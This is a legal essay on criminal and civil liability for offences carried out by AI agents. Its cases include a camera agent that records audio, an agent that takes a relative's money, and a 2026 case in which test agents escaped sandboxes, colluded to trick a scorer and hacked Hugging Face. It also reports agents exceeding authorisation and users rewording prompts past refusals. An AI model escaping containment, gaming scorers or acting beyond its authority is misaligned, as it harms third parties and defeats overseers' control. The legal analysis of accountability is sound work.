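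The householder is the most natural candidate for the person who used the camera to record, which is the conduct element, because they gave the instruction, control the devices and receive the files. But the offences also require intention, which Illston, relying on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, took to exclude "accident or mistake". A householder who asked for security and never thought about sound does not meet that standard. One who asked the agent to "find out what the cleaner says about me" would have intended the eavesdropping, even though the agent chose to use the microphone.

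The other possible actor is the company behind the agent. In *Taylor*, Illston inferred intention because ConverseNow had contracted with Domino's and tailored its software to Domino's phone system. The product's purpose was to record calls. The maker of a general-purpose agent can more plausibly argue that nobody there meant to record this living room, unless it designed the agent to turn on audio by default or advertised the agent as a way to listen in.

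Claimants are already challenging design choices of this kind. Granola, a rival of Otter, captures sound from the user's own computer and does not appear as a meeting participant. It offers ways to notify the others, but a complaint discussed in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) objects that these are optional and that the user has to switch them on. Makers of home devices are obvious targets too. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports on a suit against Google over the data its Nest cameras collect about people walking past.

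### When leaving the setting on becomes an offence

On Friday the householder finds the audio files and does nothing. On Monday the cleaner returns, and the camera records again. The setting is the same as last week, but the householder now knows about it.

A prosecutor could argue that the householder is now using the camera to record. The English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969) supports this argument. Fagan drove onto a police officer's foot, perhaps by accident, and refused to move when the officer told him to. The court treated the car's pressure on the foot as a continuing act, which became an assault once Fagan decided to leave the car there. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession similarly counts as an act if the possessor knew they controlled the thing for long enough to get rid of it. On the same reasoning, a householder who knows about the microphone and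 has had a fair chance to turn it off is deliberately using it.

This works for a verb such as "uses", which can describe something that goes on for days. It is less convincing for the Computer Misuse Act, which requires knowledge when the person causes the computer to perform the function. If an agent checks the former flatmate's camera every hour, and the user finds out on Friday, the user gave the instruction before knowing. The prosecution would have to show that letting the schedule run causes each new check. It would not have this problem if the user then told the agent to continue.

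The alternative is to treat the failure to turn off the microphone as an omission. That requires a legal duty to act, and neither the Wiretap Act nor section 632 expressly requires anyone to switch a device off. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter woke to find that his cigarette had set fire to the mattress, and he moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, knew about it and did not take the steps within his power to deal with it. An English court could apply that reasoning to a device a user had set going. American support is narrower. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts recognised such a duty for two people who accidentally started a warehouse fire and did not report it, but it referred to risks to life. Recording a chat poses no such risk, so an American prosecutor would do better to argue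 continuing use.

The Wiretap Act also punishes using or disclosing the contents of a communication, but only if the person knows or has reason to know that they came from an *unlawful* interception. If last week's files were recorded by accident, listening to them is probably not a federal crime.

If one of the friends notices the microphone and objects to the householder, the objection has the same effect as the householder finding the files. Once the householder has had time to act, any further recording is deliberate. But if the householder tells the agent to stop and reasonably believes its reply that it has, any further recording is again a mistake on the householder's part.

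In California, the friend's objection may weaken her claim that the conversation was confidential if she keeps talking, because it shows she knew the microphone was on. If the householder promises to turn it off, the friend can reasonably expect privacy again. The cleaner, who doesn't know about the microphone, has that expectation throughout.

The friend might instead speak to the camera, so that only the agent receives her objection. If the agent leaves the microphone on and tells nobody, the householder still does not intend to record her, unless the householder has been ignoring the agent's alerts to avoid finding out, which a court might treat as wilful blindness.

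## What must the user have intended or known?

The householder's guilt depended on what they knew about the microphone. Most offences an AI agent might carry out work the same way. Once a court decides that the user caused the event, the user's state of mind usually determines whether it was a crime.

Suppose a man's AI agent can use his email, browser and bank account. An old email contains the password to his aunt's online banking, because he once helped her pay a bill. The agent signs in as the aunt and moves $5,000 from her account to his without her consent. We will vary only what the man told the agent beforehand.

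Suppose also that the law forbids causing money to leave another person's bank account without that person's consent. This invented offence has fewer elements than real theft and hacking statutes, so it is easier to see which mental states the prosecution could prove. It has one result (the money leaves) and one circumstance (the aunt does not consent). Assume the court has already found that the nephew caused the transfer.

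### An explicit order

The nephew types, "Use the password in my email to move $5,000 from my aunt's account to mine. Don't tell her." He wants the money to leave her account and knows she hasn't agreed, so he acts purposely. Purpose also satisfies any statute that requires only knowledge, recklessness or negligence. According to Just Security, using an AI in such a case leaves the user's liability essentially unchanged, just as using a human accomplice would not reduce it.

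Evidence of the user's intent is unusually good, because a user has to give an agent the order in words and the service often keeps a copy. People who ask accomplices to steal rarely do so in writing. Krook argues that courts can stop users from deleting such records, and relies on *New York Times v. Microsoft*, a copyright lawsuit. But the judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' chats, so the case is a better precedent for obtaining logs from a provider than for controlling what people erase from their own machines. If the nephew runs a downloaded model on his laptop, the laptop may hold the only copy of his instructions.

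Instructions to agents often contain conditions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the offence is meant to prevent. A user who tells an agent "If she hasn't answered by Friday, take the money" therefore has the purpose of taking it. "Take the money if she says yes" falls under the exception, because her consent removes the harm.

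The agent may also carry out the order badly. Section 2.03 of the Code, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, covers results that differ from what the defendant wanted. If the agent confuses two relatives and takes the $5,000 from an uncle, the nephew is still guilty, because a change of victim makes no difference. He is also guilty if the agent takes only $3,000.

If the agent takes $9,000, the extra loss is outside the nephew's purpose but is the same kind of harm. He is responsible for it unless it was "too remote or accidental" to have a fair bearing on his liability or on the gravity of the offence. This rule does not cover a different kind of harm, so if the agent's login attempts crash the bank's payment system, the nephew has not purposely caused the crash, though he may have been reckless.

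New Jersey's version of the section, in Justia's *Causal relationship between conduct and result*, also requires that the result not be too "dependent on another's volitional act". The nephew could argue that taking the extra $4,000 was the agent's own choice. That argument will probably fail while courts treat agents as tools, since "another" normally means another person. Hawaii has separate rules for results that diverge because of natural events and those that diverge because of someone else's volitional conduct, according to the commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-215*. A court there would have to decide which rule to apply to an agent's unexpected choice, which is not much like a natural event or another person's conduct.

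### An order with a cover story

Now the nephew types: "My aunt has agreed to lend me $5,000. Her password is in my email, so please make the transfer." The request would be lawful if this were true, but she refused last week and he remembers it. His purpose and knowledge are the same as before, and giving the agent a false reason to comply does not affect his guilt.

The prompt now supports his defence, so the prosecution needs other evidence, such as the aunt's refusal, which may be in his mailbox. There may also be an earlier conversation in which he gave the order openly, the agent declined, and he then invented the loan, which would be close to a confession. Krook would go further and make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though he acknowledges that some people do this for research. Such an offence would add little in the nephew's case, because the rewording already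 helps to prove the theft. It would matter more if the agent never made the transfer.

The case is harder if the nephew isn't sure. Suppose the aunt said she would think about it. She then emails him with the subject line "About the money", and he tells the agent to archive the email unread and make the transfer. He can truthfully say that he never learned her answer.

The doctrine of wilful blindness deals with people who avoid the facts in this way. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the company Pentalpha had copied SEB's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as having known about SEB's patent. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the defendant must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. This was a civil case, but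 the Court took the doctrine from criminal law and meant it to require more than recklessness.

Archiving the email unread is a deliberate action, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the nephew thought his aunt had probably refused. If he sincerely expected her to say yes, he was not wilfully blind, even if it was foolish to leave the email unopened.

Long logs raise a similar problem, because a user who never gets round to reading three hundred pages of an agent's activity has probably not taken a deliberate action to avoid learning what the agent did. A user who says "get it done and don't tell me how" has a weaker defence, provided he already believes the agent is probably using criminal methods.

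The *Model Penal Code* is stricter with the defendant here. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of that fact, unless the person actually believes it does not exist, and it doesn't require deliberate avoidance. But this rule covers only existing facts, such as the aunt's refusal. To prove that the nephew knew what his instruction would cause, the prosecution must show he was aware that the result was practically certain.

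### "Make money quickly"

If the nephew types only "make money quickly" and the agent finds the password by itself, the prosecution cannot prove purpose or knowledge. Krook concludes that a user with a goal like this is not liable because he had no criminal intent, but that does not follow for offences that require only recklessness. The nephew would be reckless if he realised there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agent would take someone's money without permission, and went ahead anyway.

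A general belief that AI agents sometimes misbehave is weak evidence that a user foresaw a particular crime by their own agent. Krook cites an agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency during its training, although its task did not call for it. A user could have read about that incident without ever imagining that their own agent would rob a relative.

Specific warnings are much better evidence. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about thirty times before. People had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She was charged with murder, which required her to have known that she was endangering life, but earlier warnings can also help prove knowledge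 of a risk for less serious offences. If the nephew's agent had tried to enter a colleague's account last month, and the nephew had dismissed the warning and switched off the approval step, a jury could infer that he knew the risk.

The same question arises for the man whose agent threatened his former partner. The majority in *Counterman v. Colorado*, as quoted by CBS News, considered whether the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his communications "as threatening violence". Counterman had written his messages himself, so the only doubt was whether he understood how they would come across. The man in our example had not read the messages his agent sent. The prosecution would have to show he realised that the agent might write something threatening. He asked it to get her to agree to meet, which does not prove that he did. It would be different if he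 had read a menacing sixth message and let the agent continue.

The Constitution requires at least recklessness for threats, so an American legislature cannot punish someone for a threat merely because they supervised an agent carelessly. For other offences, negligence can be enough, and a prosecutor could argue that a reasonable person would not leave a relative's password within reach of an agent that was free to make money by any means. Leaving it there is careless, but it may not be the gross deviation from reasonable care that the Code requires. Krook expects such cases to become easier to prove as the risks of AI agents become common knowledge.

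#### A program that shopped at random

In 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, tested an extreme form of this problem by creating the Random Darknet Shopper. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) reports that the program could spend $100 in bitcoin each week on random products from the darknet, a hidden part of the internet with many illegal markets. The artists exhibited the purchases, which included ten ecstasy tablets and a scan of a Hungarian passport, in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The public prosecutor seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed.

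The museum ZKM describes the program as shopping "uninfluenced by the artists", but the artists had decided where it would shop. Suppose one listing in five was for illegal drugs. Each weekly purchase would have a 20% chance of being drugs, and the chance of at least one drug purchase in twelve weeks would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Whether the artists "knew" that the program would buy drugs could depend on whether a court looked at a single week or the whole project, and on whether 93% counts as practically certain. Recklessness would be easier to prove, because the artists must have been aware of a substantial risk. The main dispute would be whether art justified taking it.

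The prosecutor dropped the case for a reason of that kind. In the artists' account of the decision, quoted by Vice, possessing the ecstasy was a "reasonable means" of starting a public debate. The authorities destroyed the tablets and returned everything else, according to Dazed's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*. The decision is of little help to users with no artistic purpose. The reasons the artists reported concern possession and display, and by then the artists knew what they were exhibiting. They do not include random selection as an excuse.

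### A lawful order carried out unlawfully

Suppose the aunt really owes the nephew $5,000, and he tells the agent to collect it. He expects the agent to send a reminder, but it signs in to her account and takes the money. He did not want the agent to take the money without her consent, so the prosecution cannot prove purpose. In a real theft case, an honest belief that he was entitled to take the money could also be a defence.

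*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a similar case from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the agent to get him access to the event, but not to make that commitment.

Yao, writing about civil liability, would use the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from the task, and would look above all at whether the agent ever presented the disputed step to the user for acceptance. That evidence is useful in criminal cases too, but a prosecutor needs to prove more than authorisation. In another of Yao's examples, an operator let a coding agent write blog posts without reviewing them, and it reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who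 had rejected its code. Authorising the agent to blog doesn't show that the operator knew what it would write.

A user who lacked the required knowledge when he gave the order may gain it when the agent asks for his approval. Suppose the agent shows the nephew a box asking whether it should sign in to his aunt's account and transfer $5,000. If he reads it and clicks "approve", he knows what will happen and can no longer rely on the lawfulness of his original order. If the box asks only whether to "continue with collection", his click proves that he acted voluntarily but shows very little about his state of mind.

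He might also have approved two hundred requests that week without reading any of them. He would not know what he had approved, but he may well have realised that it could be harmful, which would support recklessness. Prosecutors therefore need to recover the exact screen he saw, because a log entry that records only "approved" could fit any of these cases.

Yao explains that California's AB 316 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. The law applies to civil claims, and even a criminal version would not be enough to convict the nephew, because he would deny having the required state of mind, which the prosecution must prove whether or not the agent was autonomous.

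### A permission from last winter

In January the aunt is in hospital and asks her nephew to look after her finances. He buys things for her and tells his agent to reimburse him from her account whenever he does so. In June she recovers and withdraws her consent. In September the agent finds old receipts and moves $5,000 from her account to his.

Criminal law normally requires the act and the guilty state of mind to coincide. Just Security describes *mens rea* as the defendant's state of mind "at the time of the act", and the *Model Penal Code* defines conduct as an action or omission together with "its accompanying state of mind". The defendant need not be thinking about the crime when the harm occurs. Someone who posts a poisoned cake is guilty of murder even if he is asleep when the victim eats it, because posting it was the act. The same reasoning applies if the nephew orders a theft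 at noon and the agent carries it out at midnight.

When he gave the permission in January, he had his aunt's consent and no guilty state of mind, and he did nothing when the money moved. The prosecution therefore has to examine what he did and knew between June and September. If he gave the agent his aunt's new password in August, that was a new act, done knowing that she had withdrawn her consent. If he remembered the permission and left it in place, the prosecution faces the same difficulty as with the microphone, and must argue that his act continued or that he had a duty to intervene. If he had forgotten about it, he was at most negligent.

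#### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes the deal?

A civil case about cryptocurrency offers some guidance. B2C2 used a trading program on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off market prices, and B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software automatically made trades for some customers at that price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

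In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had made a mistake about the price. At common law, this argument requires that the other party knew of the mistake, and nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. The majority instead asked whether the programmer had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and had meant to exploit this. He had not, so four of the judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable (Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020)).

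The trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out that the appeal court also counted what he learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone could discover the problem after writing the program, leave it running to profit from the mistake, and still claim to have known nothing. A nephew who remembers his permission after June and hopes to profit from it is in much the same position.

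The comparison has limits. Contract law can treat a person as knowing what they ought to have known, but that is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge. The ruling also concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It made sense to consider the programmer's state of mind because the program could do only what he had written. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state matters when an AI system is not deterministic. The nephew's thinking in January is a much weaker guide to what his agent would do in September.

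One part of the Singapore court's reasoning still applies. The court asked whether the programmer knew of the *type* of mistake, not its exact details, because it did not expect programmers to predict the future. Courts applying Section 2.03 similarly ask whether the result was the same kind of harm the defendant had in mind. On either approach, a user who means an agent to steal cannot escape liability just because he did not predict which password it would use.

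### When no state of mind is required

If the invented offence imposed strict liability for both the transfer and the lack of consent, the nephew's prompts, approvals and ignored warnings would not matter to his guilt. He would be guilty if the agent's transfer were attributed to him, whether he had ordered a theft or asked the agent to collect a debt.

The *Model Penal Code* limits absolute liability in two ways. Under section 2.03(4), if the offence requires a particular result, that result must be a probable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Theft is a probable consequence of ordering a theft, but probably not of typing "make money quickly". Section 2.05 also reduces an offence to a "violation", punishable by a fine but not prison, if the conviction rests on absolute liability. Legislatures that have not adopted these provisions can be harsher.

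Krook's twenty outcomes show how much now depends on the mental element. Only the user who orders the crime is clearly liable. Ten other outcomes depend on whether the person had a particular state of mind, and five of those concern the human workers the agent hires, whose guilt depends in every scenario on what they knew. Krook also marks an anonymous user as not liable, but the obstacle there is evidence. If the police identified the user and recovered an explicit order, the user could be convicted without legal difficulty.

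His proposal for strict liability would remove many of these disputes, but it would also punish people who had no reason to expect a crime. He also suggests borrowing from Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make an animal's keeper pay for damage the animal does even if the keeper was not careless. If the animal does not belong to a dangerous species, the keeper is generally liable only if they knew about that particular animal's dangerous characteristics. Applied to agents, that rule would be a better compromise than general strict liability. It would cover a nephew who had already seen his agent try a colleague's password, but not one whose agent had never done anything similar. However, the Act concerns compensation, and a criminal conviction needs a stronger justification.

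### How might jurors divide the blame?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people respond to cases like these in five online studies with nearly 700 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which an AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. They rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also rated whether each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely it would have been without each one's contribution.

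The second study, with about 160 participants, compared three versions of Brown's role. The average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, were:

| What Brown did | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asked it to "generate money quickly" | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Only told it about his political projects and need for funds | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

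The large drop between the first two rows fits the legal distinction between an explicit order and a vague goal. The third row is more worrying because Brown had not asked the AI to do anything, yet participants blamed him almost as much as when he had asked for money. Participants also judged humans more harshly than machines in the same role. In another study that reversed the story, an AI asked a person to generate money and the person chose to hack the bank. The AI's causal rating was only about half of Brown's for the same request.

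How the researchers described the technology also changed the ratings. When they added a developer who had skipped security tests to the vague request, participants blamed the user less, but their view of the AI hardly changed. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing.

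These ratings are better evidence of the intuitions jurors may bring to court than of how a jury would decide. Participants read what Brown had asked for and what the AI had decided, which a jury would have to work out from logs and testimony. They did not discuss the case with each other or hear a judge explain the mental element, and nobody asked them whether Brown was guilty of an offence. The studies also used only one kind of crime. A prosecutor may benefit from describing the agent as a single tool in the user's hands, while a defence lawyer has reason to describe each of its parts and call the developer as a witness.

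## If no human meant the offence, can a company be the actor?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, was running them and had set their task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. xAI could blame the person who asked Grok for a picture, and Perplexity could point to the shopper using its agent, but no customer had asked OpenAI's agents to do anything. The only possible actors are the company, its staff and its software.

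### The break-ins of 2026

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent attacks a practice program and captures a hidden "flag" to prove it succeeded. They were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments (sandboxes). "The models were told to hack," KQED explained, but nobody told them to break into another company's servers. They got into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

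Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat at the exercises, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

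The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour. The investigation therefore did not examine the company's safeguards or what its staff knew, the facts a criminal court would most need.

Other companies soon disclosed similar events. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a model that reached the internet and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, cites another kind of offence, a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

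### Where a hacking charge fails

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information as a result. The agents took data from Hugging Face, which had not let them in. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity would probably not help OpenAI argue that someone else gained the access. That ruling attributed the access to a customer using their own account. Here there was no such customer, and the agents were running in OpenAI's own research environment.

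The charge fails because the act must be done "intentionally". OpenAI meant to run a test, and no public evidence shows that anyone there wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew they were doing so. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies intended the hacks. He said an agent might be acting intentionally, but that it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

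A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI did intend its agents to break into computers, and that only the target changed. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a nephew who orders an agent to rob his aunt is still guilty if it robs his uncle by mistake. But the nephew intended a robbery, while OpenAI intended its agents to attack practice programs, which it had the right to authorize. OpenAI is more like an archer at an archery range whose arrow hits a passer-by. The archer may have been reckless, but had no unlawful purpose that the law could transfer from the target to the victim.

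Proving recklessness would not be enough to sustain a charge under this Act. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Another requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional unauthorised access. A company that was careless about its sandbox therefore commits neither offence.

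The case would change if somebody at OpenAI had noticed the attack and let it continue. The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. A manager who missed the signs was at most negligent, but if a manager understood them and kept the test running, like the householder who finds the microphone on and leaves it recording, a prosecutor could argue that any later access was deliberate.

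### Should prosecutors try?

Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. He and Raj do not necessarily disagree, because Raj was discussing intention. But Zweiback's approach needs an offence for which recklessness is enough, such as a state law against recklessly damaging property. Recklessness is not enough for the unauthorised access itself.

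The federal government has shown little interest in such a case. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau could not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. OpenAI belongs to neither group, because it built its models lawfully and then lost control of them itself. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. When Tucker's article appeared on 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the hacks.

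President Trump had already directed the Attorney General, in his 2 June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. A president cannot add an offence to the criminal code or remove an element from one, so prosecutors must still prove intentional access. The order's wording best fits a user who sends an agent to steal something.

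### California's civil case

State officials have been more active. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August over what *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California served its own in September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026). On 16 November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court.

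Bonta's civil suit relies on two state laws. He alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safe testing were misleading and so violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices. He also alleges that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

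Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted to hack anyone. The California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had decided to test models in an exploitable environment, without proper oversight, when it knew the models were dangerous. On this theory, the wrongful act is the company's own decision to run the tests that way, so the court does not have to decide whether the agents' conduct was also OpenAI's.

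OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and to stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs doesn't help OpenAI argue that the attack was unforeseeable, though it may make the lawsuit look unfair. If every major lab knows that agents can behave this way, OpenAI had reason to expect it too.

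The nonprofits are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law, and their defendants include Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices, and claimants can prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another law. If the nonprofits rely on the federal hacking statute, they face the problem of intention again, but they avoid it if they prove deception or unfairness instead.

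### A fuel tank, a test car and two dogs

Recklessness is enough for some serious offences, particularly those defined by a death or injury. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To convict the company of reckless homicide, a prosecutor would have to prove that it launched the test in conscious disregard of the risk that the test could kill someone, but not that anyone meant to access the hospital's system. A company may therefore be guilty of a homicide that results from a break-in but not of the break-in itself.

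Prosecutors in Indiana tried this approach against Ford in a case that Just Security treats as the main precedent. Three people died when the fuel tank of their Ford Pinto caught fire after a crash. The state charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew about the design flaw but chose to save money. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. A manufacturer can therefore face trial for a death it did not intend, but a known defect may not be enough to persuade a jury to convict.

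In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Prosecutors instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty in 2023. Krook worries that police may blame a worker hired by an AI agent simply because they can find that person. Something similar may have happened in Tempe. The driver's job was to watch the car, but Uber had designed a test that depended on one person staying alert. Nobody appears to have had an equivalent role in the Hugging Face attack, so prosecutors may have no individual to charge instead of the company.

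Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed her neighbour, was in a much worse legal position than Ford or Uber because the warnings she received had been so specific. Just Security suggests that a developer could face similar liability if it received repeated, credible warnings of serious harm and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. General awareness that AI can be dangerous would not be enough.

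OpenAI described its agents' behaviour in July as "unexpected" and "unprecedented". A company can only say that about the first such incident. According to California, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether those incidents gave more warning than Knoller's thirty or so depends on what the agents did. An agent that used an unapproved website gives much less warning of a dangerous attack than one that stole a password.

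The company's response also matters. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. A company that takes precautions after a first incident is not disregarding the risk, even if those precautions later fail. But if OpenAI made that promise and then resumed testing with the same weaknesses, prosecutors would have a much stronger case.

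### Helping a guilty user

When a user deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, the company might be an accessory. OpenAI could not have been an accessory to the attack on Hugging Face, because there was no guilty user for it to have helped. When there is a guilty user, the prosecution typically has to prove that the company wanted the crime to succeed.

Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Backpage ran a website full of prostitution advertisements. Prosecutors alleged that its staff edited them to remove explicit offers of sex for money, coached customers on getting past its moderators, and expanded the business to profit from this market. The prosecutors charged seven people under a federal law that requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others on at least one charge each.

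FedEx delivered drugs for online pharmacies that supplied customers without valid prescriptions. According to the indictment, it continued after several official warnings and after learning that some of the pharmacies' owners had been arrested. UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial in 2016. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally.

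FedEx gave the illegal pharmacies the same service as everyone else, whereas Backpage's help was useful mainly to people selling sex. That difference best distinguishes the cases, although the FedEx prosecution was dropped and so set no precedent. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had helped the group by letting it use their platforms. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and providing a generally available service was not enough.

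The company whose agent sent eleven messages to the man's former partner resembles FedEx if it sells a general-purpose assistant. Even if its staff know that a few customers harass people, they probably did not help this man on purpose. The company would be much more like Backpage if it advertised a feature that opens a new account whenever a recipient blocks the user, and its support team advised customers on wording that avoids harassment filters. The "spicy mode" that Virginia and Oregon say xAI built into Grok raises the same issue, because a design choice may be evidence of whom the company meant to serve.

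An AI agent complicates the comparison because it provides individually tailored help. Backpage's employees had to edit each advertisement, and prosecutors could use that work as evidence of the employees' intentions. An agent can rewrite a thousand advertisements in the same detail without any employee seeing one, so its edits are much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

### Could an agent count as an employee?

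A company has no mind of its own, so courts must attribute somebody's state of mind to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held a railway guilty because its assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for a customer. Under American federal law, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

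This rule can be harsh. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could be guilty even though its employee had acted against its policy and express instructions. If courts treated OpenAI's agents as employees, the company could not avoid liability merely by showing that it had told them to stay in the sandbox.

Just Security predicts that this kind of liability will become more likely as companies delegate decisions to AI agents. But the railway was guilty because its manager was guilty. An AI agent cannot commit an offence under current law, so it cannot make the company guilty in the same way. To convict the company on this basis, a court would have to treat software as a person for this purpose alone, which would be difficult after the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant as "a tool, not a person".

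Even then, the July attack might not satisfy the rule. The agents were trying to solve tasks that OpenAI had set, which suggests they were acting within the scope of their work. But most seem to have joined the attack to trick OpenAI's scorer, which made the test less useful to the company. They were not obviously acting for OpenAI's benefit, just as an employee who cheats on a staff exam is not obviously acting for the employer's.

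American law can also build a company's state of mind from what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew everything. Suppose one engineer at an AI company sees unexplained internet traffic, another knows that the sandbox has a flaw, and a third reads a complaint from outside. Together they might know that the agents have escaped. That could prove the company's knowledge, but it is much harder to construct an intention from three people who did not have it.

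Civil courts don't face this difficulty if carelessness is enough for liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by presenting the chatbot as a separate entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal did not have to treat the chatbot as an employee.

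### Developers on trial for running software

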